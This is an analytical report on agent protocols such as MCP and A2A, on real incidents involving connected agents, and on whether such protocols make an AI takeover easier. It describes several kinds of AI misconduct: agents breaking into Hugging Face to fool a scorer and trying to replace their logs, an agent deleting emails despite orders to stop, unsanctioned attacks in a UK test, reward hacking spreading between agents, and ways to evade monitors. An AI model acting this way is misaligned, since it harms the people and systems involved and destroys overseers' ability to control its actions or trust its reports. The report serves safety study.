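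Kale is most concerned about the identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the one for a shopping cart, which the model handles as ordinary text. If a server assumes that anyone who presents a cart's identifier owns the cart, an outsider who obtains the identifier can use the cart. To prevent this, the server needs to check on every request that the cart or long-running job belongs to the signed-in user. Kale also points to a new feature that displays a server's own web pages inside the AI application, where a faulty page could do some harm even though the application isolates it.

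Descope, which sells login software, describes the July version differently. It says authorisation stayed mostly the same and the additions documented what careful operators were already doing. Both accounts can be right, because operators who already checked every request have little new to do, but others may have relied on sessions for protection that sessions were never designed to give.

Kale identifies real duties for operators but gives no evidence that attackers have exploited the change. The headline describes what happens when a server skips the check. The main weakness is that so many operators would have to perform these duties correctly, and evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests that many do not even require a login, which is a simpler task.

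### Gateways and approval prompts

A company with many MCP servers can put a gateway in front of them, a program that every request must pass through. The gateway can reject callers without a valid token, record each call, and check for changes to tool definitions. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency recommend this kind of central control. The company then has to get the rules right once, instead of relying on each server's developer to do so.

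The tool-name header that Model Context Protocol added in July makes gateways easier to build. But a tool's name shows only that an agent is trying to send an email, not whether the user chose the recipient. A gateway also can't monitor a server that runs entirely on someone's laptop. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* therefore recommends further controls, including safer ways to run tools and limits on which outside services to trust.

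Dhamsania does not compare attack rates with and without a gateway, so the case for gateways rests on reasoning. That reasoning is strong for missing logins and excessive permissions, because a program can check both exactly. It is much weaker for prompt injection, because the request itself may be valid.

Some companies sell filters that try to recognise malicious text. Willison distrusts them, and regards catching 95% of attacks as a failing grade in web security. Relying on the model's own judgement is no safer. Wiz tested an agent that refused a direct request for credentials but handed them over when the researchers described the same action differently.

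Approval prompts let the user review an action before the agent takes it. They work best when the user can see exactly what will happen. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the most successful attacks kept the requested action but changed one of its inputs, and they succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. An approval screen that showed only the tool's name would look normal during such an attack. MCP's specification recommends showing the inputs as well, but the user still has to notice the wrong one.

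People will not read hundreds of prompts carefully. Kearns's GitHub agent example made roughly 590 tool calls in one run, and approving them at five seconds each would have taken about 49 minutes. Products are moving away from constant approval. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several plans. Approval is more likely to protect people if products require it only for a few serious actions, such as paying, deleting files or writing to someone new.

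### One place to log, restrict and revoke access

An agent that operates a browser generally uses the accounts its user is already logged in to. The website may be unable to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, and it usually has no read-only version. To end the agent's access, the user may have to log out or change a password.

With OAuth, an agent that connects through MCP gets its own token, which the user can limit to certain actions and cancel without affecting anything else. The application can record the tool, inputs and time of every call, and these records are far easier to search than a series of screenshots. Anthropic lets administrators set up MCP connections for a whole organisation through the organisation's existing login system, so one department can decide who has access to what.

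These advantages depend on how people set up the servers. Fewer than a third of the servers Zhou and colleagues counted used OAuth. A fixed key is harder to limit to one user, and an open server has no access to revoke. People who connect tools at home also have no administrator. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that connecting one application to many servers makes it harder for security teams to enforce their policies.

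A common format also helps attackers search for targets. Wiz explains that one simple program can query any MCP server, which will normally return a list of what it can do. People are already running such searches, and SANS, a security training organisation, found MCP opening messages from 49 different addresses in a set of web server logs, more addresses than for any other kind of probe in the data. Wiz advises companies to start by running the same search on their own networks.

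## What has gone wrong, and did it depend on the protocols?

Eight incidents between May 2025 and November 2026 show what harm connected agents, and the software built for them, have done. They are more direct evidence of harm than scans, which can find open servers that nobody has ever misused. MCP played some part in four of the incidents.

An incident depended on a protocol if it would not have happened without that protocol, given what the same people would probably have used instead. This is rarely certain. A company whose MCP server leaked data might have made the same mistake with another kind of connection, or might never have built a connection at all.

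### Faults in connected software

Asana, which sells software for organising projects, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with customers' records (TechRadar, *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*). A bug let some users see data that belonged to other organisations. According to the security company UpGuard, the bug was apparently there from the first day. Asana found it about five weeks later, on 4 June, took the server offline and notified customers on 16 June. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* reports about 1,000 affected customers and no evidence that anyone exploited the bug.

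Asana described the problem as a bug in its own code. Any online service has to keep its customers' data separate, and MCP's message format doesn't cause a server to mix that data up. But Asana wrote the code because there were assistants that supported MCP, which made a new connection worth building. If it had written a separate connector for each assistant, it might have made the same mistake anyway, or only in one of them.

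The second case was deliberate. A developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. The package let agents send email and imitated the software of Postmark, an email delivery service. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September. That version still sent emails but also sent copies to the developer, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*. The developer deleted the package after Koi Security, the firm that discovered the problem, got in touch.

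Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 total downloads. Some may predate the harmful version or come from automated systems, so probably fewer than 1,643 people lost emails.

Criminals had put imitation packages on npm for years before MCP existed, and an ordinary email library could have copied messages in the same way. MCP created demand for a Postmark server, and Postmark had not yet put its own on npm, so developers who looked there could find the imitation but not the original.

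The best-documented case of 2026 happened at Mittwald, a German web host. Its MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to the system where they manage their websites. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that an intruder used a flaw in this server to compromise 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days.

According to Mittwald's timeline, reproduced in *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026), the intruder first tested the flaw on 21 October. On 27 October the intruder opened a new account and broke in within minutes. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off. The intruder had obtained session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in, and each token gave access to every project its user could reach.

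A second attack followed on the night before 12 November, while the MCP server was still offline. The attackers used a flaw in Mittwald's public website, and the company found no sign that they had reached its internal systems. The website was therefore also a weak point, but the MCP server had given much more valuable access.

The first attack could not have happened in this form without an MCP server. It is less clear whether MCP itself caused the flaw, because by 13 November Mittwald had not disclosed whether the flaw was in its own code or in a shared MCP library. If it was in a library, other companies' servers could have it too. Mittwald now refers customers to its command-line tool, so they can do without MCP, though perhaps less conveniently.

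Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI, because the logs sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can work that fast too, and Mittwald gave no other evidence.

Smaller cases also involved servers without a login. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that an attacker reached a production database at Chainstack after the company left an MCP server with administrator rights open in a development system. *Open House*, by UpGuard's Pollock (2026), reports that Square Yards, an Indian property platform, left a database open in a similar way. Pollock regards MCP servers as "just another service" between a data store and the internet.

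Another UpGuard article, *Shared Context*, puts more blame on MCP servers. It argues that they can bypass other products' built-in protections, because a database on a private network becomes public if someone connects it to a public MCP server. The two views are compatible. Any badly configured web service could expose a database this way, but MCP has led many people to set up web services quickly, including people who would not otherwise have written one.

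### An espionage campaign with Claude

Software was at fault or under attack in the Asana, Postmark and Mittwald cases, but in the campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, people used an agent to attack others. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

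Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Claude sometimes claimed that passwords worked when they did not, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

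The percentage measures how much work Claude did, not how much each part mattered. Choosing a target takes one decision, while examining its systems may take thousands of requests. Outside security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that would let others check its account.

MCP connected Claude to the group's tools, most of which were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. Claude Code can also run commands directly, and the office-software tests by Bechard and colleagues suggest that agents work at least as well that way as through MCP. MCP probably saved the group some programming, but a state-sponsored team could have done that work itself, so the campaign would very likely have gone ahead without the protocol. The campaign did need a capable model that could keep working through a long series of steps.

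### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Early in 2026, many people began running their own agents with OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp, and can read email, run commands and browse the web. Many users' agents therefore had access to private data, read text from strangers and could send information out, and no company checked this combination.

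One of the best-known accidents happened that February to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It began deleting emails without approval and kept going despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Yue said the inbox was so large that the program had shortened the conversation history and lost the instruction to wait.

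Nothing in this account points to a fault in a protocol. Any agent that had permission to delete emails and lost the instruction to ask first could have done the same through a browser. Read-only access, which is easier to arrange through a structured connection, would have prevented the deletions.

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post but people could read the posts. Within days it listed about 1.5 million agents. Widely shared posts described a new religion, proposed a private language for agents and expressed hostility to humans, which made the forum look like the early stage of a takeover scenario.

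The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to the internet. The database contained login tokens for the 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. It also showed that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook could not check whether an agent had written a post, so a person could post as an agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate autonomous posts from human-influenced ones by looking at when accounts posted. OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a regular schedule, which is disrupted when a person steps in. Li traced six of the most famous episodes and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to judge.

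Regular timing is also weak evidence of autonomy. An owner can tell an agent to found a religion and then leave it to post on schedule, and a simple script would post even more regularly than a language model. The true share of independent posts could therefore be lower than a timing test suggests. Li's results still rule out treating the famous posts as evidence of the goals agents pursue when nobody prompts them.

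Moltbook showed that agents with thousands of different owners can meet without A2A. An agent joined by reading a page of instructions and posted through the site's own API. The leak came from an ordinary, misconfigured database, so it did not depend on an agent protocol either.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The benchmark it used, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no intended access to the internet or other agents, and with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

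Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198. An agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in an internal store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. Other agents found the request and replied, and agents began using the store as a message board.

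Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

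Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* adds that Hugging Face's first alert warned of exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Along the way, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's own platform was unaffected. Between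 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team rebuilt the package store for other reasons and cleared the board without understanding what it was. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it four days later.

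The incident did not depend on MCP or A2A. OpenAI gives some agents a tool for communicating with others on the same task, but these agents did not have it and improvised a channel. They reached Hugging Face through exposed credentials and software flaws. OpenAI believes the habit of seeking out other agents came from training that let models delegate work. If so, OpenAI's training mattered more here than the connections it gave its models.

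Of the eight incidents, this one most resembles *AI 2027*. Many copies of an unreleased model worked together on one company's computers in ways the company had forbidden and did not understand. In the scenario, OpenBrain also trains its agents in groups. In the slowdown ending, the safety team catches Agent-4 partly by reading Agent-4's messages. OpenAI's agents also left messages in more or less readable English, but for weeks nobody recognised their importance.

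The resemblance is only partial. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, whereas Agent-4 has long-term aims and hides them from its makers. The agents also got in each other's way, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had blocked its work and ignored requests to pause. Even so, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

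### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK government's AI Security Institute discovered a related problem on 28 July. It had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and had switched off the filters against misuse. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

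*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute tested seven models and that the most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and considered the test conditions unlike commercial use of the model.

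The agents needed only ordinary internet access to do all of this, since it lets an agent contact the same public websites as a person. This case resembles the scenarios less than the break-in at Hugging Face does. The agents did ignore the limits of their task, but the institute had given them internet access, and the count of 19 actions is not evidence that a large group worked together.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four other incidents that the company found in cybersecurity tests. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are weaker evidence that Claude disregards limits, because an agent that attacks what it believes is a practice target may be doing its job. Here too, the connection was ordinary internet access, not an agent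 protocol.

### Where the gravest cases arose

The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in are the most serious of the eight cases. The espionage campaign used an open standard but probably didn't need it. The Hugging Face break-in arose inside a laboratory, much as the scenarios would lead you to expect, and used no open standard. In the cases where an MCP server or package was essential, at Asana, Postmark and Mittwald, the harm was a data leak or a break-in of a kind familiar long before agents existed.

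This favours the scenarios' focus on laboratories, but less strongly than it may appear. Laboratories test their most capable models with safeguards off and ask them to do things like break into software. An agent that books meetings has a weaker model, more safeguards and no instruction to attack anything. Test sandboxes are supposed to be cut off from the outside, so nobody would expect to find an MCP connection in one. The laboratory cases show that agents can do serious harm without the protocols, but not what equally capable and persistent agents would do if someone gave them hundreds of working connections.

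Judging each incident separately also tends to understate the protocols' role. Suppose 1,000 companies would have connected their data to AI assistants without a standard, and 1% of such connections have a serious flaw, which makes 10 flawed connections. If a standard makes connecting so easy that 3,000 companies do it, there will be 30. An investigator could truthfully describe each of the 30 as an ordinary mistake rather than a flaw in the standard, although 20 of them would not exist without it. The Asana flaw may likewise exist only because a standard made connecting easier, but that case alone cannot settle the question.

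None of the eight incidents involved A2A or a payment standard. This is only weak evidence that these protocols are safe, because few agents buy anything unsupervised and nobody has published figures for A2A tasks.

### Incidents that nobody reported

The public knows only about incidents that someone noticed and then chose or was required to disclose. In March 2026 UpGuard found an open MCP server with sensitive data from a private equity firm. The data became inaccessible after UpGuard wrote to two employees at their personal addresses, but the firm never replied or disclosed the exposure. Most such exposures presumably go unreported. Security companies also have a commercial reason to look for problems with new technology and to announce the first problem of a given kind.

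Laboratories and evaluators keep detailed records of what their agents do, so they can search for incidents afterwards. The UK institute went back over about 40,000 transcripts after its discovery. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home, or a small firm with a forgotten MCP server, has no comparable records. This difference alone could make laboratory incidents look more common and more serious than incidents elsewhere.

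Laboratories can also limit what others learn. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the message boards of May and June and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators stated that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. The investigators had no access to the main model. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's (2026) estimate.

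On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent, since the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their first data proved too limited. Both points are fair, but the objection casts little doubt on the central findings, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a failure of its own controls.

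According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Until AI companies do this and businesses report failures of connected agents in a similar way, the eight cases below can show how things go wrong, but not how often each kind of failure happens.

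| Incident | Actor | Harm | Role of the protocol | Resemblance to the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, May–June 2025 | No attacker, a bug in Asana's code | Data of about 1,000 customers open to other organisations, no known misuse | MCP gave Asana a reason to build the faulty server | None |
| Postmark imitation, September 2025 | A dishonest developer | Copied emails, from a package with 1,643 downloads | MCP created the demand, but an ordinary email library could have done the same | None |
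| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state, using Claude | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | MCP connected Claude to its tools, but the command line would probably have been enough | Slight: an agent did most of the work, but people directed it |
| Moltbook, January–February 2026 | No known attacker, a badly configured database | 1.5 million agents' login tokens and 35,000 email addresses exposed | None | Slight: people were probably behind many of the alarming posts |
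| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | A user's own agent | Deleted emails | None known | Slight: the agent ignored orders to stop |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | Private data and credentials taken, dozens of servers affected | None, as the agents improvised a channel | Strong: copies of an unreleased model escaped one company's control |
| UK test, July 2026 | Mostly Claude Mythos 5 | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known lasting harm | None known, as ordinary internet access was enough | Partial: agents ignored the limits of a test |
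| Mittwald, October–November 2026 | An unknown intruder, possibly using AI | 56 customer projects compromised | The MCP server was the way in, but the source of the flaw is undisclosed | None |

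## Would connected agents make an AI takeover easier or harder?

The Hugging Face break-in went part of the way along the path that takeover scenarios describe. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control only after four things have happened:

1. A company trains a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, and the model becomes far more capable inside the laboratory.
2. Copies of the model work together towards those aims.
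3. The copies obtain resources and access, such as computers, money and influence over officials.
4. People can no longer stop them, even if they try.

The story needs all four. Connections between agents affect each of them differently, and some of the effects make a takeover harder.

### Why the danger stays inside the laboratory

Agent-4, the misaligned model in *AI 2027*, never tries to escape from its data centre. OpenBrain catches it sabotaging safety research, but in the ending where the race continues, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

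Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained this choice in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Someone might catch an escaped model. Even if nobody did, the models still inside the leading companies would soon overtake it, because those companies own most of the world's AI chips. A model that stays can win its company's trust and then the government's.

Agent protocols do little to change this reasoning. An MCP server can give a model access to a customer database, but not to hundreds of thousands of chips. A model with a wallet could rent some computing power, though Lifland doubts that a runaway model could gather much without anyone noticing.

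The scenario acknowledges in a footnote that it could be wrong about escape, partly because copies outside the data centre could act quickly, without waiting for human approval. The protocols do make a difference here, because an escaped model could do more with many connected services available than without them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, also expects the danger to begin inside a laboratory. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra's personal judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the next stage Cotra describes, agents set up a hidden operation on their own company's computers and draw later, more capable models into it. This route doesn't require an open standard, because the agents would already be on the computers they needed.

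### Ready-made channels between agents

A ready-made channel such as A2A could help copies of a misaligned model coordinate, but copies of one model can evidently coordinate without a standard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents improvised their own channel, and according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), some risked their own chance of success to help the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs of the British test coordinated through public code repositories.

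Agents with different makers have more use for a shared protocol. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of such agents could reach general ability without anyone immediately recognising it. This could also happen suddenly, if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing work among existing agents. They warn that if standards make connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

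Connecting agents would remove a takeover's need for one exceptional model in one laboratory, but it would not give the agents a shared aim. A hotel's booking agent and an airline's agent can together arrange a trip that neither could arrange alone, yet each still works for its own company. Such a network could fail badly, through price collusion or a chain of errors, without taking control of anything.

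Anderson suggests that agents might come to share an aim through recruitment. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help than one with a modest goal, so it is more likely to recruit others, and the groups that form will tend to have ambitious goals. Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face evidence is mixed, since the agents there pursued no goal beyond passing their test. Contact can also lead to conflict. When Anthropic gave Claude agents clashing instructions for the same codebase, they tried to shut one another down and some resorted to sabotage.

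### Access that people have already granted

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned models have to prove useful to gain access. Agent-4 takes over OpenBrain's cybersecurity because it is good at it, and Agent-5 gains autonomy as it proves its value to the government. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, persuading people to deploy the system widely is not very difficult, because they already wanted to.

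With connected agents, companies grant much of this access before a dangerous model exists. A company that connects an assistant to its mailboxes, customer records and payment system bases that decision on the current model. When the assistant's maker replaces that model with a more capable one, the connections normally stay in place. If the new model were misaligned, it would start with access that Agent-5 had to win. This is the best argument that the protocols make a takeover easier.

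But most of this access is small, scattered and hard to combine. Suppose ten million people each sign a mandate that lets an agent spend $100. That adds up to $1 billion, but if each mandate names one shop and one kind of item, the agents could only place small orders for things like shoes and groceries. They couldn't pool the money to buy a data centre. Banks would also notice spending on that scale. A wallet with no spending rules is more flexible, but few people have given an agent one with much money in it.

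The reply works less well for business systems, where one connection with administrator rights may matter more than connections to a million calendars. For takeover risk, the number of connections is therefore less of a concern than which ones reach cloud computing accounts, software that many other companies install, or the AI companies themselves.

### Who could still pull the plug?

Agent-5 puts off an open coup partly because humans could still "pull the plug". Revocable credentials give people more ways to stop an agent. A company can cancel an agent's token without shutting down a data centre, and a mandate expires by itself.

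Tomašev and colleagues propose adding circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt agents when, for example, transactions between them suddenly multiply. An agent that broke the rules would lose its credentials and any deposit it put down. The researchers argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can regulate the messages and payments between agents, whereas a model's internal reasoning is opaque.

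Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, and in a network no single organisation sees all the activity. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign exploited a similar weakness by dividing its work into pieces that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. Anderson writes that this defeated Anthropic's monitoring. If the group had instead spread the pieces across models from four companies, each company would have had only some of them to examine.

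Stopping one agent doesn't stop the jobs it has passed to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to trace and halt every delegated task, but under the A2A protocol, an agent can only request that a task be cancelled.

A related weakness of records is that an agent may alter them. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents repeatedly tried to replace the logs of their actions with evidence of honest work, mostly without success. Connections make tampering harder. An agent that buys something leaves one record with the shop and another with the payment company, and it would have to break into both to remove them.

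People may also be unwilling to revoke access they depend on. In the scenario, officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be as disabling as losing both a laptop and a best friend. A firm whose agents handle every order could cancel their tokens in a minute, but it would then have no staff to take over the work.

Another hope is that small early failures will lead to repairs. There are signs of this. OpenAI changed its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring after the July incident, and Platformer reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the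 models could do in the institute's 2025 exercises, which simulated a loss of control at an AI company.

Fixes also tend to address the specific failure that prompted them. Leaks from open MCP servers, for example, have encouraged stricter login requirements, which would not stop a misaligned model with valid credentials.

### Thirty agents and three model families

Whether a network of agents is less monolithic than OpenBrain depends partly on which models the agents run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A bank's agent and the shop's agent it deals with may therefore be the same model with different instructions.

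Using several agents as safety checks helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a harmful request has to pass five agents, each of which misses one such request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If they share a model and make exactly the same mistakes, all five will miss it once in ten. Real agents would fall between these extremes, since they have different instructions and see different information. For this reason, Anderson recommends that a program monitoring an agent run a model from a different family.

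Running on the same model does not give agents a common plan. The copies at a bank and a shop share no memory, and each has only the access its own company granted. Reliance on one model also has an advantage, because its maker can correct or withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once, though thousands of businesses might then stop working at the same time.

The index counts products but doesn't measure how much each is used, so it cannot show whether one model handles 30% or 80% of agents' work. No published figures on that seem to exist. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), and only four of the 30 products had safety evaluations specific to the agent.

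Spreading AI among more developers brings its own dangers. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes an ending called "Decentralised Mayhem". In it, people remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. The result is lasting mistrust and constant vigilance, but not a takeover. In another scenario, a handful of companies become so dominant that governments may be unable to challenge them.

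### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited working around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the test's expected answer.

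When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so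 the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

These networks provide little direct evidence about agents from different companies, because every agent in them ran the same OpenAI model. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 separately. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Claude agents might therefore slow the spread of cheating in a network that mixed the two models, but the experiments didn't include one. Claude models may not always behave this well, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

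The agents also learned by reading one another's code. A2A keeps an agent's internal workings private, which should make this copying harder. Shared code repositories and common records don't have that protection, and companies can share them without any agent protocol.

The habit also mostly faded once the conversation ended. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A takeover would need aims that last for months, and these results are weak evidence of such aims. They are much stronger evidence that testing an agent alone can miss what it does in a group.

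### Agents that check other agents

Connected agents might catch misbehaviour as well as spread it. Lifland expects several companies at a similar level to be safer in some ways than a single leader, because there would be more centres of power and companies could use their own models to look for rogue ones. *AI 2027* has a single leader mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by publication, but changing the scenario to match would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely.

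Rivalry would protect people only if some of the models were on people's side. Lifland thinks that if all the companies' models were misaligned, the models could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. The American and Chinese systems do this in the scenario. A closer race could also make each company less willing to slow down.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence on whether one company's AI can defend against another's. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading models, whose safeguards blocked the work, and then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. The defences caught the intruders only after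 the agents had taken data, but they did catch them, so Semafor's technology newsletter was too harsh in concluding that countering rogue AI with other AI "came up short" in a real test.

OpenAI's agents did nothing to check one another. Platformer reports that a search of the records found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

According to the technology news site tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One copy found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems. Other copies then audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although nobody had told them to. This split among identical copies counts against the picture in *AI 2027* of an Agent-4 collective with few internal factions. Vaid notes,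 however, that the agents that complained could not stop the cheating. A company that wants agents to check one another has to give them a way to report problems and have a person read the reports.

### Losing control without a takeover

All of this assumes that AI systems set out to gain control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without anyone, human or AI, trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

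Kulveit and colleagues point to an earlier account by Critch and Russell that matches their own concern. In it, much as in Critch's production web, automated companies prefer to deal with one another because those deals close faster. Agent protocols bear on this more directly than on anything in *AI 2027*, since A2A and the payment standards are meant to make trade between automated companies cheap. No model has to be misaligned in the scenarios' sense, and revoking one agent's credentials would achieve nothing, because every agent would be doing its job.

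Anthropic has described a similar path. It suggests that some institutions could come to consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper than people, and that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make interactions between agents go well.

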